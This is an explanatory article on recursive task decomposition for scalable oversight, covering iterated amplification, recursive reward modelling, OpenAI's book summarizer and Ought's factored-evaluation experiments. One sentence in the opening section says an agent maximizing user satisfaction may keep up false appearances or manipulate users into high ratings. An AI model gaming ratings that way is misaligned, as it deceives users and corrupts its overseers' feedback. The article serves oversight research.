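# Recursive Task Decomposition for Evaluating AI Work, and What Long-Context Models Changed

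## What recursive task decomposition is and which problems it was meant to solve

Recursive task decomposition is a method for work that is too long or too hard for anyone to do or check in one piece. A person or a program splits the task into smaller tasks, and keeps splitting those until each piece is small enough to do or judge directly. The answers at each level are then used for the tasks one level up. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind proposed versions of the method in 2018 to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot supervise directly, and OpenAI tried it in 2021 on summaries of whole books.

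A model's one-page summary of a 100,000-word novel can be fluent and have a plot that makes sense without matching the book. The direct way for a judge who has not read the novel to check the summary is to read the novel. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the account of OpenAI's trial, reports that paid readers took over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and over an hour more to write a summary. One of the small summarizing tasks into which the project split its books took less than a fiftieth of that time. The paper estimates that the human labour needed for 100,000 small demonstrations and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

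Scalable oversight refers to methods that give a reliable training or evaluation signal on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Developers could measure something easier, such as how often the words in a book summary relate to the book's topic, but training strongly optimizes whatever they measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to collect and usually tracks real benefit. An agent that learns to maximize it may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

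### How human judgements train a model

People can teach a model to summarize in two ways. They can write summaries themselves, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Or they can read two summaries that the model has produced and pick the better one. Such comparisons are too few to score every output during training, so developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the reward model takes a post and a summary of it and returns a number r. Its training makes the gap between two such numbers predict the human choice:

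```
P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
```

When two summaries have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizing model to write summaries with a higher r, with a penalty for drifting far from the model that imitation produced.

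All of this depends on the person who picked A over B. If she has not read the novel, she picks the text that sounds more like a summary of a novel. The reward model learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trains the summarizer to write text that sounds that way.

The model is also limited by its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, defines this as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models in OpenAI's book project had a window of 2,048 tokens. The average book in that project had about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each, or roughly 120,000 tokens in total, enough to fill nearly sixty windows. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens for a model released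 in September 2026, and the same book would fill about an eighth of it.

### Decompose and Respond

Wu and colleagues reduce the method to two operations. Decompose asks for the answer to a simpler task. Respond answers the task in hand, given whatever answers to simpler tasks have come back, possibly none. In outline:

```
do(task, answers):
    choose one:
      Decompose -> pick a simpler subtask
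                   a = do(subtask, no answers yet)
                   return do(task, answers + (subtask, a))
      Respond   -> return an answer to task, using answers
```

The procedure is recursive because it calls itself on each subtask. It generates one subtask at a time, so later subtasks can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the task is to write a research report on climate change interventions. Decompose might return the subtask of listing the most promising ones. Completing that subtask requires knowing how effective it is to reduce food waste, which a person can research directly.

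The calls form a tree. Leaf tasks are at the bottom, and a person or model does them on the original material without splitting them further. Composition tasks are higher up and take the answers to the tasks below them as input. A task's height is the length of the longest path down from it to a leaf, so leaves have height 0 and the final task has the greatest height. For the novel, a leaf task is to summarize a passage of a few hundred words, a task at height 1 is to summarize a run of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book.

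Books are easy to split because a fixed rule can cut the text by length, so the model only has to learn Respond. No such rule exists for the climate report, so whoever runs Decompose must already know which questions matter. Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how many natural tasks can be split well at all.

### Two proposals from 2018

The first proposal is iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues. A person, H, answers a question, Q, with help from copies of the model being trained, X. In each round, H poses a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of rounds, H writes an answer to Q. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to predict the team's answer in a single step, and H repeats the process with copies of the improved X.

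At first X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X starts by learning the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X can answer, and X learns those answers too. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines the results, and it takes H's place in producing X's training data. The team can be inefficient, because X can still learn from it even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

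One example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. These questions split further, down to details such as average waiting times. Somebody must then weigh cost against usefulness, which is a value judgement, and X is supposed to learn such judgements from how H combines the answers.

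Once trained, X answers in one go, without the tree of subquestions. It may reach its answer by a different route from the one H took, including by treating the problem as a whole. The paper presents this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Iterated amplification therefore uses decomposition to produce training targets, and doesn't require the finished model to decompose anything.

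The evidence in 2018 was thin. The paper tested five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, and used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human, H. The trained model, X, learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. These results are evidence that the training loop can be stable and efficient, but the paper says plainly that they shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, says the method assumes that people can name the smaller parts of a task and can do very small instances of it, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The post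 splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The question about interaction is the difficult one, because nobody can answer it by considering the servers or the routers alone.

The second proposal, recursive reward modelling, keeps the reward model and helps the person who supplies the judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes a chain of agents. People train the first agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback on a task they can judge. Each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps them evaluate the work of the next agent, Aₖ. If Aₖ writes a fantasy novel, the agents helping to evaluate it might summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the agents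 that do them in the same way.

The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where there is hardly any output to inspect, but argue that it holds again if the person also requires an explanation. They describe the gain from recursion in logical terms. In plain reward modelling, the agent looks for an x that passes a check φ, written ∃x φ(x). With one helper, this becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning the agent must propose an x that passes the check whatever y the helper responds with. Each further level adds another alternating quantifier, and with it a harder class of problem.

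Two weaknesses of the method were known from the start. First, the subtasks have to cover the whole task. If no helper looks at the novel's dialogue, the new agent can do anything with it without being penalized. Second, it was an open question whether one agent's mistakes would grow during the next agent's training.

### Splitting the work and splitting the judging

Leike and colleagues regard their scheme as a form of iterated amplification, with a reward model in place of imitation. The difference matters in practice because imitation requires a tree of subtasks that produces the answer, while training a reward model only requires help in telling good answers from bad ones. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates this with a question about grammar. Ought was a non-profit that studied factored cognition, the hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each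 sees only a small part of the problem. When its participants split the work, one of them might receive the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and return a list. When they split the judging, a participant chooses between two existing answers, such as "dog" and "cat". If the choice is too hard to make at once, the participant breaks it into smaller parts and leaves the answers as they are. Ought calls this second approach factored evaluation.

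In March 2019, Ought switched from decomposing the task of writing an answer to decomposing the task of evaluating one. One reason was that rebuilding an answer through a tree of subtasks is wasted effort if an expert or a model can already write a good one. This reason gets stronger as models improve, because a single model can write more without help. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and trees that produced answers to any question of interest grew extremely large. For training, a demonstration shows what good behaviour looks like but not how bad a near miss is, while a judgement between two answers provides the data a reward model needs.

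OpenAI's book summarizer used decomposition for both writing and evaluation. The model wrote its summary through a tree of smaller summaries, and people judged each one against the short text directly beneath it. A model that can read the whole novel doesn't need the tree to write a summary, but the person judging that summary still hasn't read the novel.

### The reading limit and the judging limit

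That one tree addressed two problems, which makes them easy to confuse. The first, the reading limit, arises when a text is longer than the model can take in, or use well, in one pass. The second, the judging limit, arises when a person lacks the time or expertise to assess the finished work.

A task can exceed a model's context window and still be easy for a person to evaluate, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model has to find one letter of resignation in an archive of ten million words. The archive does not fit in a window of 1 million tokens, but a person can check the letter in a minute. Machine code, which Leike and colleagues list among the things that people struggle to evaluate, is an example of the reverse. A page of it fits in any context window, but most people could study it for a week without knowing whether it was right.

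Someone who spoke for the book project made much the same distinction in an online discussion, *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*. The commenter said the point for oversight was that the amount of human data required does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows with its logarithm (presumably because a longer book adds levels to the tree only slowly). Getting a model with a window of about 2,000 tokens to summarize a whole book was, in the commenter's words, "more about capabilities than alignment". The commenter added that a proper study of oversight would want to use the longest context the model can handle.

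A longer context window therefore directly eases only the reading limit. Claude Fable 5.1 can read the whole novel at once, but a person judging which of its two summaries is more faithful still has twelve hours of reading to do. The longer window may help her indirectly, because a model that has read everything can answer her questions and point her to the relevant passages. Wu and colleagues would have liked to do something similar, letting people and models return to the original text when the lower summaries were confusing, and they name limited context length as one reason they did not try it. But a judge who relies on the model's answers without checking the passages is trusting claims about a book she has not read, and even if she checks them, she cannot easily notice a passage the model left out.

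Splitting up a task makes up for judges' lack of time more easily than their lack of expertise, because many people can each read a little. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere might use a large body of AI-written research to judge whether a new AI system is safe. They expect that experts will still disagree on some of the subtasks, such as how much a given experiment shows about the system. Combining the answers is also hard. Ten papers may each suggest that the system is safe but all rely on the same doubtful assumption, and anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues think splitting still helps as long as people judge each subtask more reliably than they would judge the whole, but they do not know how often this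 is true of such research.

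## How OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books

OpenAI published its book summarizer in September 2021. The model was a version of GPT-3, then the company's main language model, and it could summarize a book of any length even though it could read only about 1,500 words at once. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), described the project as the first large-scale experiment in extending human supervision to tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

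Wu and colleagues worked mostly with novels because they expected fiction to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A program can often produce a passable summary of a news article by copying its first few sentences. But a sentence in a novel usually reports one small event, so a good summary has to contain statements that appear nowhere in the book.

### Cutting a book into small tasks

A simple program with no learned components split each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly a page and a half, cutting at blank lines where possible. It used rules of thumb to remove publishing details and other front matter. If any remained, the labelers (the paid workers who wrote and judged summaries) had instructions to leave the summary empty. A random seed shifted the cuts, so one book could produce several different trees.

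The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, and the model summarized that. Further up, the program joined up to eight summaries at a time, until only one was left. An average book came out like this:

| Height | What the model summarizes | Tasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | about 600 tokens of the book | about 200 | 128 tokens |
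| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | about 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | about 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | the summaries from height 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

Wu and colleagues don't give the number of tasks at height 2, but 20 summaries in groups of up to eight make three tasks. About nine in ten of the tasks are therefore leaves.

Each step was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*, one of the examples in OpenAI's online demonstration. The model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to one summary of 116 words. Anyone who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the intermediate summaries to the lines of the play it came from.

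A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without what came before, so the model also received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, it had the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. At height 1, thirteen summaries of 128 tokens took up 1,664 of the 2,048 tokens in the context window, and the new summary could take up to 192 more. That left 192 tokens for everything earlier in the book, so the program dropped the oldest text first.

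The team began with separate models for the leaves and for height 1. A single model trained on both did better, and from then on the team used one model for every task in the tree.

### The training loop

Training repeated the following steps:

1. Cut books into trees, and run the best available model from the bottom up to produce the inputs for the higher tasks.
2. Pick a task from a tree.
3. Have labelers write a summary for that task, or compare summaries that models have written.
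4. Train the summarizer to imitate the written summaries, and train a reward model to predict the comparisons.
5. Use reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

Labelers judged summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also considered abstraction, meaning whether a summary described larger arcs and themes or just listed events. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, they picked the one that made better use of its length, because a preference for longer summaries would have taught the model to fill all the space it had. They compared each summary only with the text the model had summarized, even when that text was a faulty summary of the book.

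The recipe for the last two steps came from an earlier OpenAI project on short posts from the website Reddit, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described in 2020. During reinforcement learning, the summarizer's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

```
R = r - β × log( P_new / P_old )
```

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary. P_new is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, and P_old is the same probability before reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to imitate people. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Wu and colleagues used 0.02 for most runs. At that value, a 100-token summary loses one point if the new model is on average 1.65 times as likely as the old one to choose each token. A one-point gap between two summaries corresponds to a 73% preference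 for the higher-scoring one.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep summaries close to the kind that the reward model has learned to score, and to discourage the model from writing everything in one way. Even with the penalty, Wu and colleagues' model at one point strongly favoured summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". In response, they started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained by imitation, rather than from the best one trained by reinforcement learning.

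Each task was a separate episode, so the reward for one summary had no effect on the training signal for any other. For example, if a leaf summary of a detective novel keeps a small clue on which the ending depends, and this improves the final summary, the model is still rewarded for the leaf only as a summary of its own page and a half of text.

Wu and colleagues later thought their leaves had been too big. The reward model worked less well on them than on the Reddit posts, whose summaries were under 48 tokens long. They wrote that they might have seen encouraging results much sooner with shorter passages.

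### Training on the model's own summaries

At the leaves, the model's input is mostly text from the book, which never changes. At higher levels, the input is summaries written by the model or an earlier version of it, so the input changes whenever the model does.

Suppose the current model writes choppy leaf summaries that name every character. Labelers compare height-1 summaries of these leaf summaries, and the next model learns to condense choppy text full of names. The same round of training also makes the model's leaf summaries smoother, with fewer names, so on the next book its height-1 inputs differ from the text it was trained on. The team can collect new comparisons on the smoother summaries, but training on those changes the leaf summaries again.

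Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. The term comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), who use it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. In their example, a system that recommends content changes the mix of people who use it. The problem is older than language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes it in programs that learn by copying an expert. After a mistake, such a program can end up in a situation the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make more mistakes. The paper's remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the program reaches. Wu and colleagues did something similar by generating the labelers' material with the best model they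 had, although each round of training made that material out of date.

A related problem still affects newer models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

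That is encouraging, up to a point, for a summarizer that reads its own earlier summaries. The models in that experiment could always look up the correct number in the list, and Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. A model working at height 2 of a book tree has no access to the book. If a lower summary names the wrong character as the one who died, careful reasoning might reveal a contradiction with another summary, but it can't recover who died in the book.

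The team's main defence was to train from the bottom of the tree upwards, in three phases:

- **First leaves.** The model trained only on the 10 to 13 passages at the start of each book. Labelers usually worked through these in order, which saved reading time but meant that they had seen more of the book than the model had.
- **First subtree.** When the leaf summaries looked reasonable, the team added the height-1 task that joins them.
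- **Full tree.** The model trained on tasks from every part of the book and every height.

This order also saved labour, because there is little point in paying people to compare summaries of bad summaries. Wu and colleagues had no formal rule for when to move on, and did so when the models seemed good enough.

In the full-tree phase of reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues picked a level of the tree at random and then a task at that level. The model first summarized the texts for the tasks directly below, then combined its own summaries. The rest of the tree came from the model from before that round of reinforcement learning, or sometimes from an even older one, so some of the training material was already out of date. Wu and colleagues suggested that generating new trees during training might be better, but did not test this.

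### What the labels cost

Reading and summarizing a whole book took a labeler over 13 hours. One of the small tasks, either writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons, generally took 10 to 15 minutes. A whole book therefore took over 50 times as long as a single task.

The leaf tasks were quicker. Labelers spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage, 4 minutes writing a summary of it and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so reading added only 0.8 minutes to each one. By this estimate, a comparison took 2.3 minutes and a written summary took 6.5. In practice, comparisons took only 1.8 minutes each.

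The project's labour would have produced at most 2,000 whole-book summaries, whereas Stiennon and colleagues released nearly 65,000 comparisons from their work on Reddit posts, which are far easier to summarize. Wu and colleagues considered cheaper ways to get whole-book summaries, but study guides on the internet cover only a few hundred famous books, and the team found it difficult to get contractors who had read a book to write several summaries that differed much. Even with enough examples, training a model to go straight from book to summary would have required working out which of 100,000 words had made a summary good or bad.

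People who evaluate book summaries today face similar costs. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) used human annotators to check the summaries of just one book, and cites a price of $200 to $250 and 10 hours of work per book, not counting the time to read it.

Comparisons are quicker to collect than written summaries, but a choice between two summaries gives at most one bit of information, while a written summary may contain thousands. It was therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning on comparisons was a good use of labelers' time. In the Reddit project, models trained this way had beaten the human-written summaries, but Reddit users had written those summaries for their own posts, and Wu and colleagues thought many were poor.

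OpenAI ran a fairer test on the first leaves, using a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The same trained labelers supplied both the written summaries and the comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 summaries. With 10,000 of each, it did clearly better than a model trained on 20,000 summaries. Imitating written summaries brought less and less improvement as more were added. The advantage of comparisons was larger still when measured in hours of labour.

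### How good the summaries were

To test the models, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote a summary each, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. When comparing two model summaries, they agreed on which was better nearly 80% of the time. The team tested three models at each of two sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. One had learned by imitation from the full tree, one by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one by reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each model wrote three summaries of every book, with the text cut into passages at different places each time. Moving the cuts changed the results considerably.

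All 40 books were newer than GPT-3's training data. This mattered because a model may already know a famous novel. When the team changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could also draw on what they remembered of famous books. Their summaries based on the full text were usually better than their summaries from memory, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other classics, the ones from memory were often better. Using new books didn't completely keep prior knowledge out of the GPT-3 summaries. One of the books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a summary of it mentioned characters who appear only in the trilogy.

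Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. OpenAI notes that 6 is close to the average for human-written summaries. But the model was scored on 120 summaries, three for each of 40 books, so 5% is only about six summaries, and its average score was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the separate tasks in the tree, because the final summary contains the errors from every level beneath it.

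Reinforcement learning clearly helped the larger model and helped the smaller one less. Two summaries of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash, show its effect. The model trained by imitation wrote that the boy is famous because he survived, then repeated the sentence until it ran out of space. That summary scored 1. A summary that scored 6, from the model trained by reinforcement learning, covers the boy's injuries, his move to his aunt and uncle's home, the $7.3 million he inherits from a man named Mark, and his visit to the crash site.

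Even the better summaries often read like lists of events. They also lacked context, because the model saw only a page and a half of the book at a time. The six nonfiction books scored significantly higher than the novels and took five of the top seven places. Wu and colleagues warned against using the model where accuracy matters. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat (*OpenAI unveils model that can summarize books of any length*) that the company had no plans to release it.

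### Results on two public benchmarks

The team also tested the models on BookSum (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that pairs paragraphs, chapters and whole books with reference summaries. On whole books, the larger OpenAI models beat the earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. They also did much better on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. The final summaries were too short for a fair comparison, so the team joined the summaries from one level below and submitted those. Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had been trained on some of these books.

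The other benchmark, NarrativeQA, consists of questions about books and film scripts. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, designed the questions to require an understanding of the whole story. Wu and colleagues gave their model's summaries, instead of the books, to a separate question-answering model. OpenAI at first claimed the best results so far, but changed this to "competitive" after learning that an earlier system had done better. That system scored 32 on one version of ROUGE, and OpenAI's scored 21.

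NarrativeQA was a doubtful test in any case. The largest GPT-3 model, given neither the book nor a summary, beat all earlier systems on every measure except that version of ROUGE, where it came very close. It had presumably learned about many of the stories during its original training, so it is hard to say how much of a good score comes from the summaries.

In a smaller trial, the team ran the whole tree again for each question and asked the model at every step to answer it or summarize whatever was relevant. By the researchers' own count, this method correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, while the ordinary final summaries contained the answers to only 10. A fixed summary has to leave things out before anyone knows the question. But processing the whole book again for each question took a lot of computation.

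### Training on the full tree did not help

The first subtree contains 10 to 13 leaves and one task that joins them, out of roughly 220 tasks in the tree. A model trained only on first subtrees gets no feedback on the middle or end of any book, or on any summary above height 1. Yet on the 40 new books, these models did about as well as models trained on the full tree. The last and most heavily trained full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team had already seen the decline in the ratings for individual tasks, and used the earlier model for its other results.

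The benchmark results are broadly similar. On BookSum, the first-subtree model scored 43.2 on ROUGE-1 and the full-tree model scored 41.5, although the full-tree model did very slightly better on BERTScore. On NarrativeQA, the first-subtree model was ahead by half a point.

Collecting more feedback on the higher-level summaries did not improve the final summaries, and this matters more for scalable oversight than the scores do. A labeler can judge a leaf summary by reading a page and a half of the novel. To judge a summary of half the book, she has to rely on summaries the model wrote. The project was supposed to show that people can still give useful feedback when they rely on the model in this way.

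The extra feedback may have been unnecessary. Joining eight summaries is much like joining twelve, so a model that has learned to do it for the opening chapters may already be able to do it for the whole book. That would be good news for summarizing books, but the result may not apply to tasks whose upper levels require different skills. In the climate report from the previous section, learning to look up the effect of reducing food waste does not teach a model to weigh that effect against the cost.

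Wu and colleagues looked for problems in the training. They had done little to tune the settings of the largest models because each run used so much computing power. They also suspected the data from higher in the tree. Summaries got worse at each level up, and labelers agreed with each other less often when the text they worked from was less coherent, which made their comparisons a noisier signal for training the reward model. If so, the team may have moved up the tree before the lower summaries were good enough.

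The mix of tasks may have been wrong too. Only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning were leaves, compared with nine in ten in a real tree. The best full-tree model was worse than the best first-subtree model at the lower tasks and better at the higher ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over a whole book. But the last full-tree model got lower ratings at every height, so Wu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the mix explained the drop. They allowed that the model's poorer leaf summaries might have hidden an improvement at the higher tasks.

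Most of these explanations account for the lack of improvement but not for the decline. The team first guessed that the imitation-trained model or the reward model had gotten worse, but both were about as accurate on the lower tasks as the versions trained on first subtrees. This suggested that the problem arose during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues could not rule out that the reward model became less reliable as the summarizer changed, that the training code had a bug, or that the decline was chance variation between runs.

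## Experiments and tools that divided reasoning among workers with little context

Ought worked on questions where someone has to decide which subtasks are worth doing, a decision that OpenAI's book project did not require. In 2018, Ought began testing factored cognition with people as the workers, because the language models of the time could not do the reasoning.

### Question trees and programming relays

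Ought's first two prototypes were Patchwork, which ran on the command line, and Mosaic, a web app. In both, a worker opens a workspace containing one question. She can answer it or write subquestions, and each subquestion becomes a new workspace. Pointers stand in for longer texts, so she can pass on a document without reading it. By mid-2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with one person doing all the work in a tree of workspaces.

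The command-line work was partly about automation. Software that stores what a person did with a question can repeat those steps when the same question comes up again. Ought tested this in Affable, the successor to Patchwork, on expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After a programmer had worked through two small expressions by hand, the software could evaluate any other expression by itself, though few questions about the world are as regular as these expressions.

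Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They generally had 90 seconds in each workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

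Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would be better. It also added "oracles", people with full background information who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative, to save time for the interesting ones. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

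In the same months, Ought ran a second experiment, Relay, that did not use a tree. Each programmer worked for ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code, then left notes and a program for the next person, who had seen none of the earlier work. There were 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in all. The players solved four problems.

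One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the whole ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because one wrong line of code was still there at the end.

Solving four out of 40 problems is a better result than it sounds. Attempts averaged seven per problem, or about 70 minutes in total, and Ought expected a player working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and Ought had no comparison group of people working alone. Relay showed that handing over unfinished work hurts beginners' performance, but not how far practice would reduce this effect.

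### Judges who could not read the review

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting the work of producing answers to splitting the work of evaluating them. The new experiments addressed the judging limit by creating an artificial gap between a judge and the experts she had to supervise.

The judge's question might be what a critic thought of an album reviewed on the music website Pitchfork. She could read at most 650 characters, less than the full review. Two experts who had read all of it each gave her an answer, but one was trying to trick her. She could ask up to six follow-up questions. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review and their location in it.

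Each follow-up question started the game again. Both experts answered it, and a different judge, with the same reading limit, had to decide which answer was honest. The process ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking another question.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that people would discover good ways of questioning the experts by playing to win, but many tactics they found suited the rules of the game or the style of music reviews and would not have carried over to other questions. A single careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and have them vote.

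The trees also grew very large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. In response, Ought had the two experts agree on one path through the tree to explore and concede everything else.

One strategy proposed that year was to have the experts set out a complete argument at the start, and then to check it piece by piece. Ought's next experiment largely followed this approach.

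### The January 2020 argument experiment

In each trial, an expert read an entire Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". She had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. She then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the argument.

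Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, they saw the claim with several supporting subclaims, each with its own quotes.

Each participant saw only one step of a depth-2 argument and never saw the review. For the top step, she read the claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. For a lower step, she read one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true.

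At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and checked whether it was above a threshold. It accepted a claim only if every step passed. Its priority was to avoid accepting false claims.

With no argument to read, participants were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of 51 claims. Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that worked best at each depth, accepting as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

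| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the results. Even the guesses at depth 0 scored 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Depths 1 and 2 differ by only about one claim in each row, which Ought did not consider evidence of a real difference.

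The depth-2 trees exposed bad steps in some of the false arguments. Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its estimates, then looked at the weakest step in each argument. That step scored below 25% for nine of the false claims and only one true claim.

Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe what they read, including most of the false claims. The results therefore depended heavily on the settings. The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the seven or eight estimates for each step, which is close to the lowest estimate, so a single sceptic could reject a claim that everyone else believed. When Ought used the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false.

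Ought also examined individual mistakes, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims got through, and in eight cases the judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited because of its politics. He was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

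The second expert could see this gap but could not point it out. She could reply only with quotes, and no line in the review mentions what the argument left out. A person judging a summary of a novel has the same difficulty with passages the model left out.

Evidence spread across a review also caused errors. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear in several places that they were older, but no single 200-character quote could show this. The judges also rejected 12 true claims. Ought attributed six of these rejections to evidence that was too indirect for a small tree, such as a review that conveys a film's quality through a long description without ever stating it.

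### Why the human experiments ended, and how to read them

Ought wanted to let rebuttals include explanations and to build deeper trees. It hoped a depth-5 tree would be reliable for a larger set of claims, eventually including claims about whole collections of books. It published no such experiment. In *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, a later post about its new work on forecasting, Ought says it ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 but gives no reason.

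Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, later asked there whether this was the final update. He thought the results were not very conclusive and wanted to know what had happened, but nobody replied.

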